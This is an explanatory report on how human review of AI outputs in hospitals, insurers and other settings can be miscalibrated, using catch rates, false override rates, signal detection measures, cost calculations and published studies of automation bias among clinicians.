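# Managing miscalibrated human oversight of AI in medicine, finance and infrastructure

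## What miscalibrated oversight is and how it differs from system failure

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system in use and step in when its output would do harm. Hospitals, banks and grid operators depend on this oversight for decisions with serious consequences, and they face two separate risks. The system may fail, and the oversight may be miscalibrated, meaning that it suits the system poorly because people check too little, too much or in the wrong place.

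A hospital might use an AI system to check CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull, while a radiologist looks at the same scans and signs the reports. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The radiologist is the *reviewer*, a person whose job is to check the system's outputs and who can accept, change or stop them.

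Each scan has four possible outcomes, because the system is either right or wrong and the radiologist either accepts its finding or objects. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial systems of this kind with the radiologists who worked alongside them in 67 Moscow hospitals. Two experts re-read 3,409 scans drawn at random from the 439,542 the systems had processed. The published counts are enough to calculate how many scans had each outcome.

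| | Radiologist's report agrees with the system | Radiologist's report differs |
|---|---|---|
| System right (3,071 scans) | 3,055: correct output accepted | 16: correct output overridden |
| System wrong (338 scans) | 0: error accepted | 338: error caught |

A *system failure* is a wrong or harmful output from the AI system, or a stoppage. The 338 failures here were 45 missed haemorrhages and 293 false alarms. They include no stoppages because the researchers excluded scans that the systems could not process. Three rates describe the human review. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that reviewers detect and correct, here 338 of 338. The *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change or block, here 16 of 3,071, or 0.5%. The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or block, rightly or wrongly, here 10.4%.

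The override rate is a poor measure of review quality, although a deployer can calculate it from its own logs. A reviewer who objected to 10.4% of the Moscow scans at random would have the same override rate, but would catch about 35 of the 338 errors and wrongly object to about 319 correct outputs.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the perfect catch rate. First, the Moscow radiologists read every scan themselves and could leave the AI result unopened, so a report that differed from the system's finding was not always an objection to it. The study came closer to comparing two readings than to testing how well radiologists check the AI's output. Second, the experts who decided the correct answer could see both the AI output and the radiologist's report, and either may have influenced them. A *blind re-review* avoids this influence by having someone examine the case again without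 seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision. The deployer can also test reviewers with a *seeded error*, a case with a known wrong output that it places in the review queue to see whether anyone catches it.

*Miscalibrated oversight* is oversight whose scrutiny, thresholds or assumed reliability do not match the system's actual errors and their consequences. The term describes an ongoing arrangement, so a single outcome cannot prove or disprove that oversight is miscalibrated. Suppose a radiologist signs the AI's findings unread for a month in which the system happens to make no mistakes. Every scan falls in the top left cell of the table and no patient is harmed, yet the oversight is badly miscalibrated. The human reviewer can also cause harm while the system works well. In 12 of the 16 overridden scans, the system had detected a haemorrhage that the radiologist's report left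 out, and in the other four the radiologist reported one that was not there.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) sorts the failures of people and AI working together into human omissions, false alarms and similar errors by the AI, and correlated failures, where the person relies on the system and repeats its mistake. Correlated failures would go in the empty cell of the Moscow table. The paper treats omission as the typical human fault and the AI's errors as mostly causing friction. Most of the system errors on the Moscow scans were false alarms, which fits this view, but the systems also missed nearly four times as many haemorrhages as the radiologists did.

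### Where miscalibration sits

The miscalibration can be in the reviewer's judgement. The best-known form is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The AI Act mentions it by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A radiologist with this bias examines a scan less carefully when the AI has flagged nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also describes the opposite fault, in which people override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

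Oversight can be miscalibrated because of the rule that sends cases to review. If the Moscow hospitals had shown radiologists only the scans that the AI systems flagged, even the most skilled radiologists would have had no chance to catch the 45 haemorrhages among the 2,060 scans that the systems passed as clear. A deployer also cannot determine how much review a system needs from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case in which two AI systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 points when working alone, but one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability target of 76%. A rule that suited one system would lead to too much or too little review of the other.

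Miscalibration can also lie in the deployer's belief about how well review works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked) from behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which in some tasks introduced a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. In 79% of the cases where participants missed such a defect, they still rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The participants were programmers in a laboratory, so the figure should not be applied to a radiology department. But it shows why a deployer that asks reviewers how sure they are may learn very little about what share of faults they catch.

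A deployer can also be wrong about whether its reviewers can act at all. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions for the role. A hospital may list a radiologist as its safeguard even though the emergency team acts on the AI's alert before the radiologist's report arrives. Even if the radiologist reads every scan correctly, the report may come too late to prevent any harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

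### Too trusting, too suspicious

The word "calibration" comes from research on trust in machines. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use it to mean the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. In one example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits these could have brought.

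Rules and beliefs can also be wrong in either direction. A hospital that has two radiologists re-read every scan from a system that almost never errs uses their time where it does little good, while other patients wait. A deployer may also underrate its reviewers and add another check that catches no additional errors.

Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely trust reflects differences in capability. One of the three Moscow systems raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the scans without a haemorrhage, and the other two on fewer than a tenth, so a radiologist who trusted all three equally would have poor resolution. *Specificity* is how far trust is tied to a particular part or function of the system. Three quarters of the haemorrhages that the Moscow systems missed were subarachnoid, meaning bleeding in the space around the brain. A radiologist who knew this could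 check that space more carefully and other areas a little less, without changing their overall trust in the systems.

Statisticians use "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe the model alone. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, among scans to which it gives an 80% probability of haemorrhage, about 80% should turn out to have one. Oversight of a calibrated model is still miscalibrated if radiologists ignore its scores. Oversight can also be well calibrated when the model is not, if reviewers have learned from experience to discount its overstated confidence. However, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists poorly calibrated confidence scores among the faults that can mislead a radiologist, so a miscalibrated model can cause miscalibrated oversight.

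### Sensitivity and decision criterion

A reviewer who misses errors may be unable to see them, or may notice signs of trouble but not act on them. These problems call for different remedies, and they can be distinguished using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer picks out a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, where the signal is an error in the system's output.

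Each output gives the reviewer some evidence of a problem, such as a bright patch outside the area that the AI marked. Wrong outputs give more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct findings look odd. The reviewer therefore needs a cut-off, and objects when the evidence exceeds it. *Sensitivity*, with the symbol d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *decision criterion*, c, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before objecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard methods for computing such measures. In the terms of oversight:

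d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If the evidence from right and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks. A d′ of zero means the reviewer objects to right and wrong outputs equally often, like the random objector above. The criterion, c, is zero when the cut-off is midway between the peaks. If c is positive, the reviewer wants strong evidence before objecting and so tends to trust the system. If c is negative, slight evidence is enough.

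Suppose a hospital tests two radiologists on 200 AI-read scans, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Right calls | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90% | 30% | 160 of 200 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Radiologist B | 70% | 10% | 160 of 200 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

Reviewers A and B are both 80% accurate and equally good at telling errors from correct outputs. But B lets through three times as many errors as A, while A overrides three times as many correct outputs as B. Accuracy hides this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake together. It can mislead further on live work. If only one output in ten is wrong, A makes the right call 72% of the time, B 88%, and a colleague who accepts everything unread 90%.

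*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports such a shift in an experiment. In it, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with no help and some with an AI aid whose output was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. The three groups that received a recommendation required less evidence before accepting a theme than the group with no aid, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the c scale. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation showed no significant shift. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference in criterion. A "hit" in this experiment was spotting a theme, not catching an AI error, so the direction of the shift does not carry over to reviewers. The participants were also lay people solving word puzzles.

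Neither measure alone shows how good the oversight is. A criterion of zero is not necessarily best, since a hospital may want its radiologists well below zero where a missed haemorrhage does far more harm than a second look. Both measures also become unreliable near perfect scores, because z of 100% is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each cell of the table, which puts d′ for the Moscow radiologists at about 5.5. If they had accepted one of the 338 errors, d′ would have been 5.2.

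### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define oversight more broadly than one person reviewing one scan. They describe it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they divide it into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, the task or the way people work. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. They also identify who fills each layer in several settings, two of which are relevant to a hospital or a control room.

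| Layer | Head-scan AI in a hospital | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who write the reports | Controllers and their supervisors |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, heads of each type of scanning, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Experienced controllers, safety engineers, AI developers |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, with regulators and accreditation bodies outside the hospital | Compliance officers, safety assurance staff, audit and quality teams |

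By analogy, a bank might rely on the loan officer who approves a credit decision, the team that validates its models, and its compliance department.

People in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The radiologist notices a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, overrides it and corrects the report. A clinical safety officer sees that such alarms cluster in one group of patients, a governance committee restricts the AI to other groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected use and tells the vendor. The layers depend on each other for information. If a routing rule holds back scans with missed haemorrhages, the radiologist cannot notice, because those scans never reach the radiologist. Someone in the systemic layer has to sample the scans that the AI passed as clear. Conversely, a dashboard of averages can hide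 a clinically serious error that the radiologist on shift would spot at once.

The layers are roles, and one person may hold several. A radiologist who uses the AI, corrects its output and reports a recurring fault is a user, a real-time overseer and a source of information for the systemic layer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI that scores job interviews, they wrote down each person's duties and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. Specialists drew up the framework after a 2025 seminar. So far they have tried it only on paper, on four use cases, and have not measured whether deployers that adopt it suffer less harm.

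## Calculating how much risk comes from the system and how much from its oversight

A deployer can combine the system's errors and the reviewers' errors in one sum. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is k and the false override rate is f. M is the average cost of an error that reviewers miss, and V is the average cost of a correct output that a reviewer wrongly changes. The deployer can estimate e by having experts check a random sample of outputs, and can estimate k and f using seeded errors and blind re-review.

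An output is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer then misses the error with probability 1 − k. Missed errors therefore cost e(1 − k)M per decision on average. An output is right with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability f, which costs (1 − e)fV. The expected loss after review is the sum of the two:

loss per decision = e(1 − k)M + (1 − e)fV

Without review, every error goes through and the loss is eM. Review also has a running cost, r, for the reviewer's time and the delay. It therefore helps only if

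ekM > (1 − e)fV + r

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the harm and expense that it adds.

Many decision rules leave out part of this condition. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard cost-loss rule, under which an organisation sends an answer for review if the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from releasing a faulty answer. If review costs a fifth of that loss, an answer with a 30% chance of a fault is sent for review. The rule assumes perfect reviewers (k = 1 and f = 0). If reviewers caught 60% of faults, reviewing that answer would prevent 18% of the loss on average, less than the 20% it costs.

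*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for imperfect review. Its rule is that a bank should review a figure read from a document if the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the cost of review plus the loss that remains afterwards. The paper combines all the errors that remain after review into one rate, but also recommends recording missed errors and needless changes separately. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a reviewer can catch every error by objecting to everything, so the calculation has to include the false override rate.

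### A worked example

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide 100,000 claims, and a claims handler reviews each decision. The system is wrong 2% of the time, so it makes 2,000 errors. The insurer assumes that its handlers catch 90% of these errors, which would leave 200. When it tests the handlers, they catch 60%, which leaves 800.

The handlers also wrongly override 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, adding 980 errors. This leaves 1,780 wrong decisions, compared with 2,000 without review. The insurer expected only 200. Of the other 1,580, 600 come from overestimating the catch rate and 980 from ignoring wrong overrides.

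The risks from the system and from its oversight can be measured separately, but some errors have both causes. Of the remaining errors, 800 each needed a system error and a reviewer who missed it, so they cannot be attributed to the system alone. The other 980 came from oversight. Perfect reviewers would leave no errors, while a perfect system with the same reviewers would still leave 1,000, all of them wrong overrides.

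Now suppose the vendor supplies a better system that is wrong only 1% of the time, and the handlers work exactly as before.

| | System wrong 2% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors that review misses | 800 | 400 |
| Correct decisions that review spoils | 980 | 990 |
| Errors with review | 1,780 | 1,390 |
| Loss without review if M = 5V | 10,000 V | 5,000 V |
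| Loss with review if M = 5V | 4,980 V | 2,990 V |

With the better system, review leaves 1,390 errors, 390 more than the system would make alone. The handlers have half as many errors to catch as before, but slightly more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. If a missed error costs the same as a wrongly overturned decision, review at these rates breaks even when the system is wrong about 1.6% of the time, not counting the handlers' pay.

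The answer changes if a missed error does more harm than a wrong override. A missed error might deny a family money it is owed, while a wrong override might only delay a correct payment until someone looks again. If M is five times V, review reduces the loss from 5,000 V to 2,990 V even with the better system, so it is worthwhile if 100,000 reviews cost less than 2,010 V. With the older system the limit was 5,020 V, so for an insurer that spent 3,000 V on review, the upgrade would mean that review was no longer worthwhile.

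The oversight became miscalibrated when the system improved, although nothing failed, the handlers were as careful as before and no one broke a rule. A deployer that recalculates risk only after an incident would miss this, because such an upgrade causes no incident.

### Why the catch rate may not stay the same

The example kept k at 60% when the system improved, which may be too optimistic. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who decides how long to check each draft by weighing their own time against the harm from a missed error. Checking for longer makes them more likely to find an error, but each extra minute helps less. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

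Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however good the system is. The reviewer therefore catches 58% of the errors from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, but only 15% from one that is wrong 1% of the time. The better system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. If the insurer's handlers behaved like this, about 850 errors would get past them after the upgrade, rather than the 400 in the table.

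The model leaves out cases where the reviewer wrongly overrides the system, and Lijo tested it on AI reviewers, not people. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked far fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. In the model, overestimating the system tenfold also loses more time than underestimating it tenfold. If the system errs often enough that even the overtrusting reviewer keeps checking, overestimating it loses about 33 minutes per draft and underestimating it loses about seven.

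Pay can also weaken review. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the same term for missed errors, e(1 − k), but makes the catch rate depend on the reviewer's effort. It proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the system improves. By catching 60% of errors, the insurer's handlers raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with the older system but only 0.6 points with the newer one, so a bonus for accuracy would reward the same vigilance half as much.

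*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that failures increase if the number of decisions grows faster than the error rate falls. If the insurer responds to the upgrade by giving the system 300,000 claims, the system will make 3,000 errors. Handlers who still catch 60% of them will miss 1,200, compared with 800 before the upgrade.

Reviewers can make a good system's results worse. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to identify defective items by length, with help from an automated classifier. One group could barely tell good items from bad without help (d′ = 1). With a much better classifier (d′ = 2.3), they reached a combined d′ of only 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the classifier every time. They adjusted their judgement to its output only about half as much as they should have.

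*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) also measures this problem, using the share of the uncertainty about a person's choice that remains once the system's output is known. A share of zero means the output fully determines the choice. For the weaker students using the better classifier, the ideal share was 12%, but the actual share was 46%. The task was artificial, but it shows how a person can strongly influence the outcome and still make it worse.

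*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives one explanation, which is that people count the same evidence twice if they overlook how much of the AI's information they already have. The paper proves that when this happens, an AI above some level of capability does better alone than the person does, with or without its help. Training, or a display that separates new information from old, can raise that level.

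### The best decision criterion

At equal costs, the insurer's review did harm after the upgrade, but it does not follow that the handlers had nothing to contribute. They may have been objecting on too little evidence. A handler should object when the expected cost of accepting a decision is higher than that of overriding it. Signal detection theory expresses the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the handler would be to see that evidence if the decision were wrong than if it were right. The best cut-off for this ratio has the symbol β*. With correct choices costing nothing, the general formula in Douer and Meyer becomes

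β* = [(1 − e) / e] × (V / M)

The cut-off rises as errors become rarer and falls as missed errors become more costly. To convert it to the criterion c, the deployer takes the natural logarithm and divides by the reviewer's sensitivity:

c* = ln β* / d′

Handlers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions have a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 1.04. If their sensitivity stays the same, the best criterion in each version of the example is as follows, with losses in units of V.

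| System's error rate | Cost ratio | Best c | Catch rate | False override rate | Loss at best c | Loss at c = 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | M = V | 1.51 | 41% | 0.26% | 1,425 | 1,780 |
| 1% | M = V | 1.78 | 31% | 0.11% | 794 | 1,390 |
| 2% | M = 5V | 0.88 | 66% | 1.5% | 4,880 | 4,980 |
| 1% | M = 5V | 1.16 | 55% | 0.72% | 2,949 | 2,990 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the handlers object too readily with either system. After the upgrade, they should object so rarely that they catch only 31% of errors, which would leave 794 mistakes in total, compared with 1,000 without review. The handlers could recognise errors well enough to help, but their threshold for objecting was too low. Even so, reducing the total by 206 may not justify paying people to read 100,000 claims.

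If a missed error does five times as much harm, the handlers' existing criterion is close to the best one for both systems. They should object slightly more readily to the older system and slightly less readily to the newer one. Under the best criterion for each system, the catch rate falls from 66% with the older system to 55% with the newer one, so a lower catch rate does not always mean worse review. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a related choice and also finds that people should follow advice more readily when the AI is more accurate than they are.

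The formula assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. A false override rate of 0.11% depends on the far tail of one curve, where real reviewers may not match the model, so the table shows the direction of a change more reliably than its size. M is also an average, so a good value can hide a type of error that is rare but disastrous. The insurer should do a separate calculation for any such type.

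### Two reviewers are not two independent barriers

The insurer might add a second handler. If each misses 40% of errors, the share that both miss is 16% (40% of 40%) only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second handler is no more likely to miss an error the first one missed than one the first one caught.

The nuclear industry has dealt with this problem for decades. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often people in a plant make mistakes. They called it "most unusual" for a person checking someone's work to be independent of the person who did it. In their view, people's errors are more closely linked if they have similar training, status and responsibilities, or if their tasks are close together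 in time or space.

THERP has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers all five. If b is the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone and a is the degree of dependence, then

chance that the second misses what the first missed = a + (1 − a)b

Multiplying this by the first reviewer's miss rate gives the share of errors that both miss.

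| Dependence | a | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss | Left from 2,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 40% | 16% | 320 |
| Low | 5% | 43% | 17% | 344 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 49% | 19% | 389 |
| High | 50% | 70% | 28% | 560 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 40% | 800 |

A second handler also makes wrong overrides. Suppose either handler can block a decision, and their wrong objections are as strongly linked as their misses. With the older system and M at five times V, the loss is 4,980 V with one handler. Adding a second reduces it to about 3,550 V if the two are independent and 4,265 V if they are highly dependent, but doesn't change it if they are completely dependent. If M equals V, adding the second handler increases the number of errors unless the two are completely dependent, in which case it stays the same.

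These levels are rough. According to Yang and Park, nobody documented a technical basis for the values of a, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Swain and Guttmann wanted analysts to use real data where it existed. They were mainly concerned with one person doing several tasks, so applying their model to two reviewers needs care. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

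A deployer can estimate *a* from its own tests. Suppose two handlers separately examine the same 100 seeded errors, each misses 40, and both miss the same 28. If their misses were independent, they would share about 16, and the most they could share is 40. Since 28 is halfway between 16 and 40, *a* is 50%, which is high dependence. Yang and Park applied this method to eight pairs of actions by student operators on a nuclear simulator and got values from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rested on only 12 to 16 trials, so the spread may be partly due to chance.

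Dependence can also be negative, so that one person's error makes the next person's less likely. This could happen if the second handler checks harder because they know the first is careless. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) includes negative dependence in the full range of possibilities. Swain and Guttmann considered it rare in nuclear plants and left it out.

A reviewer may share blind spots with the AI system. For example, a smudged document could mislead both the system and the claims handler. The catch rate must therefore come from errors the system actually makes, or from seeded errors that closely resemble them. A handler who decides 95% of claims correctly without help may not catch 95% of the system's errors, because those errors may be in the hardest claims.

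### Treating the catch rate as a range

The insurer's figure of 60% is only an estimate. If it comes from a test in which handlers caught 30 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The insurer should repeat the calculation at both ends. It can also rearrange the break-even condition to find the lowest catch rate at which review is worthwhile:

k must exceed [(1 − e)fV + r] / (eM)

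With the older system, equal costs and no running cost, the minimum is 49%. This is inside the range, so the insurer needs more test cases to tell whether review does more good than harm. With the newer system and M at five times V, the minimum is about 20%, well below the range. A running cost of 0.01 V per claim raises it to 40%, still below the range, but a cost of 0.02 V raises it to 60%, which makes the answer uncertain again.

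The false override rate, f, also needs a range. If handlers wrongly changed 10 of 1,000 correct decisions in a test, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With the newer system and M at five times V, the loss with review in the worst case (k at 45% and f at 1.8%) is about 4,530 V before running costs. That is still below the 5,000 V loss without review.

A perfect test result is also consistent with a range of error rates. Lonkar gives the exact upper limit on an error rate after n independent trials with no errors, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If this formula is applied to missed errors, handlers would have to catch 29 out of 29 seeded errors to support the insurer's original belief that they catch 90%. The test would need more seeded errors if they resembled each other, because near-copies of one error provide little more evidence than a single case.

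*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks for payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and varies how often reviewers correct the real errors that the AI flags. When reviewers checked only the AI's flags, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of these errors, and 21 did if they corrected all of them. Combining AI flags with ordinary review raised the numbers to 24 and 27. An official could therefore choose the combined approach without knowing the exact correction rate, because it did better with reviewers who corrected 60% of flagged errors than flags alone did with reviewers who corrected them all.

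## How people reviewing AI output go wrong, and how often

The insurer's handlers in the last section caught 60% of the system's errors and overrode 1% of its correct decisions. Doctors in three recent experiments with diagnostic AI did worse on both measures, catching between 22% and 45% of the AI's errors and rejecting between 7% and 13% of its correct answers. In all three experiments, more of the doctors' final mistakes came from rejecting a correct answer than from accepting a wrong one.

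### Automation bias

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which reviewers follow a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the system did not flag.

Dratsch and colleagues ran an influential test of the first kind in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and the 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The drop in accuracy also combines the help from right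 suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omissions, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

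The harm from wrong advice may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

### Two measures of reliance

To tell when AI advice helps and when it harms, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded this for 46 physicians working in dermatology. The team built CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with citations. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

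Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight scored the same and one got worse.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of how well the physicians chose when to follow CORA:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, here 110 of 171, or 64.3%.
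- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer, here 31 of 48, or 64.6%.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. The physicians were therefore selective, but they made the wrong choice in about a third of the cases where the choice mattered.

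Both measures leave out the cases where the physician and the AI were wrong together, so neither is a catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. In 44 of these the physician was also wrong at first, and none of the 44 ended with a right answer. Physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92, a catch rate of 34%, which is about half the RSR. RSR shows how often physicians keep a right judgement after wrong advice, but a deployer needs the catch rate to calculate its losses.

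### Why citations weakened resistance

RSR differed greatly depending on whether the physicians thought CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and they thought none of its citations supported the answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). When CORA was right, apparent support raised the share of physicians who switched to the correct answer from 34.0% to 76.9%.

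It was reasonable for the physicians to give a supporting citation some weight. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of them saw support, compared with 65.8% on the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. A wrong answer that came with such a passage looked as if it had been checked. Reading the cited passages was also not an independent check, because CORA had selected them.

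Reviewers who look for evidence themselves may still trust wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to judge an AI's answers to difficult questions and let them research the answers online. Afterwards, the participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. People who start from an answer tend to favour evidence that agrees with it.

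The estimates for CORA's wrong answers are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 100% when physicians saw no support in the citations and 17% to 53% when they did. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them. Since every physician saw citations, the study cannot show whether CORA would have done less harm without them.

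### Why the published rates differ so much

Other medical studies seem to disagree about how often AI misleads doctors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 US physicians to read 750 fetal ultrasound images with and without AI, at least 28 days apart. With AI, the physicians found 88.5% of the abnormalities, compared with 54.2% without it, and raised fewer false alarms. But the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and the physicians followed about 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. These rates are approximate because some of the published percentages conflict. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

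The ultrasound figures include physicians who would have made the same mistake alone. Without AI they missed 46% of the abnormalities, so they would probably have missed many of those that the AI missed.

Two pathology studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, a threshold used in DNA testing, as the true percentage. In 38 of the 560 pairs of estimates (about 7%), the expert was correct alone but wrong with AI, in line with wrong AI advice. Only 29 pairs went from wrong to correct in line with correct advice, although estimates were on average closer to the truth with AI.

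Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found an even lower rate. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. A pathologist who was right without AI adopted its wrong answer in only 12 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%). But when the AI was wrong, the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 77.5% of the time, much as in the ultrasound study. In most of those cases, they had also been wrong without AI.

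Much of the disagreement about these rates comes from the choice of denominator. For both the physicians using CORA and the lung pathologists, the same rate can be calculated in three ways from the published counts.

| Right answers lost after wrong AI output, as a share of | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17 of 736 (2.3%) | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Decisions where the AI was wrong | 17 of 92 (18%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
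| Decisions where the AI was wrong and the doctor alone was right | 17 of 48 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |

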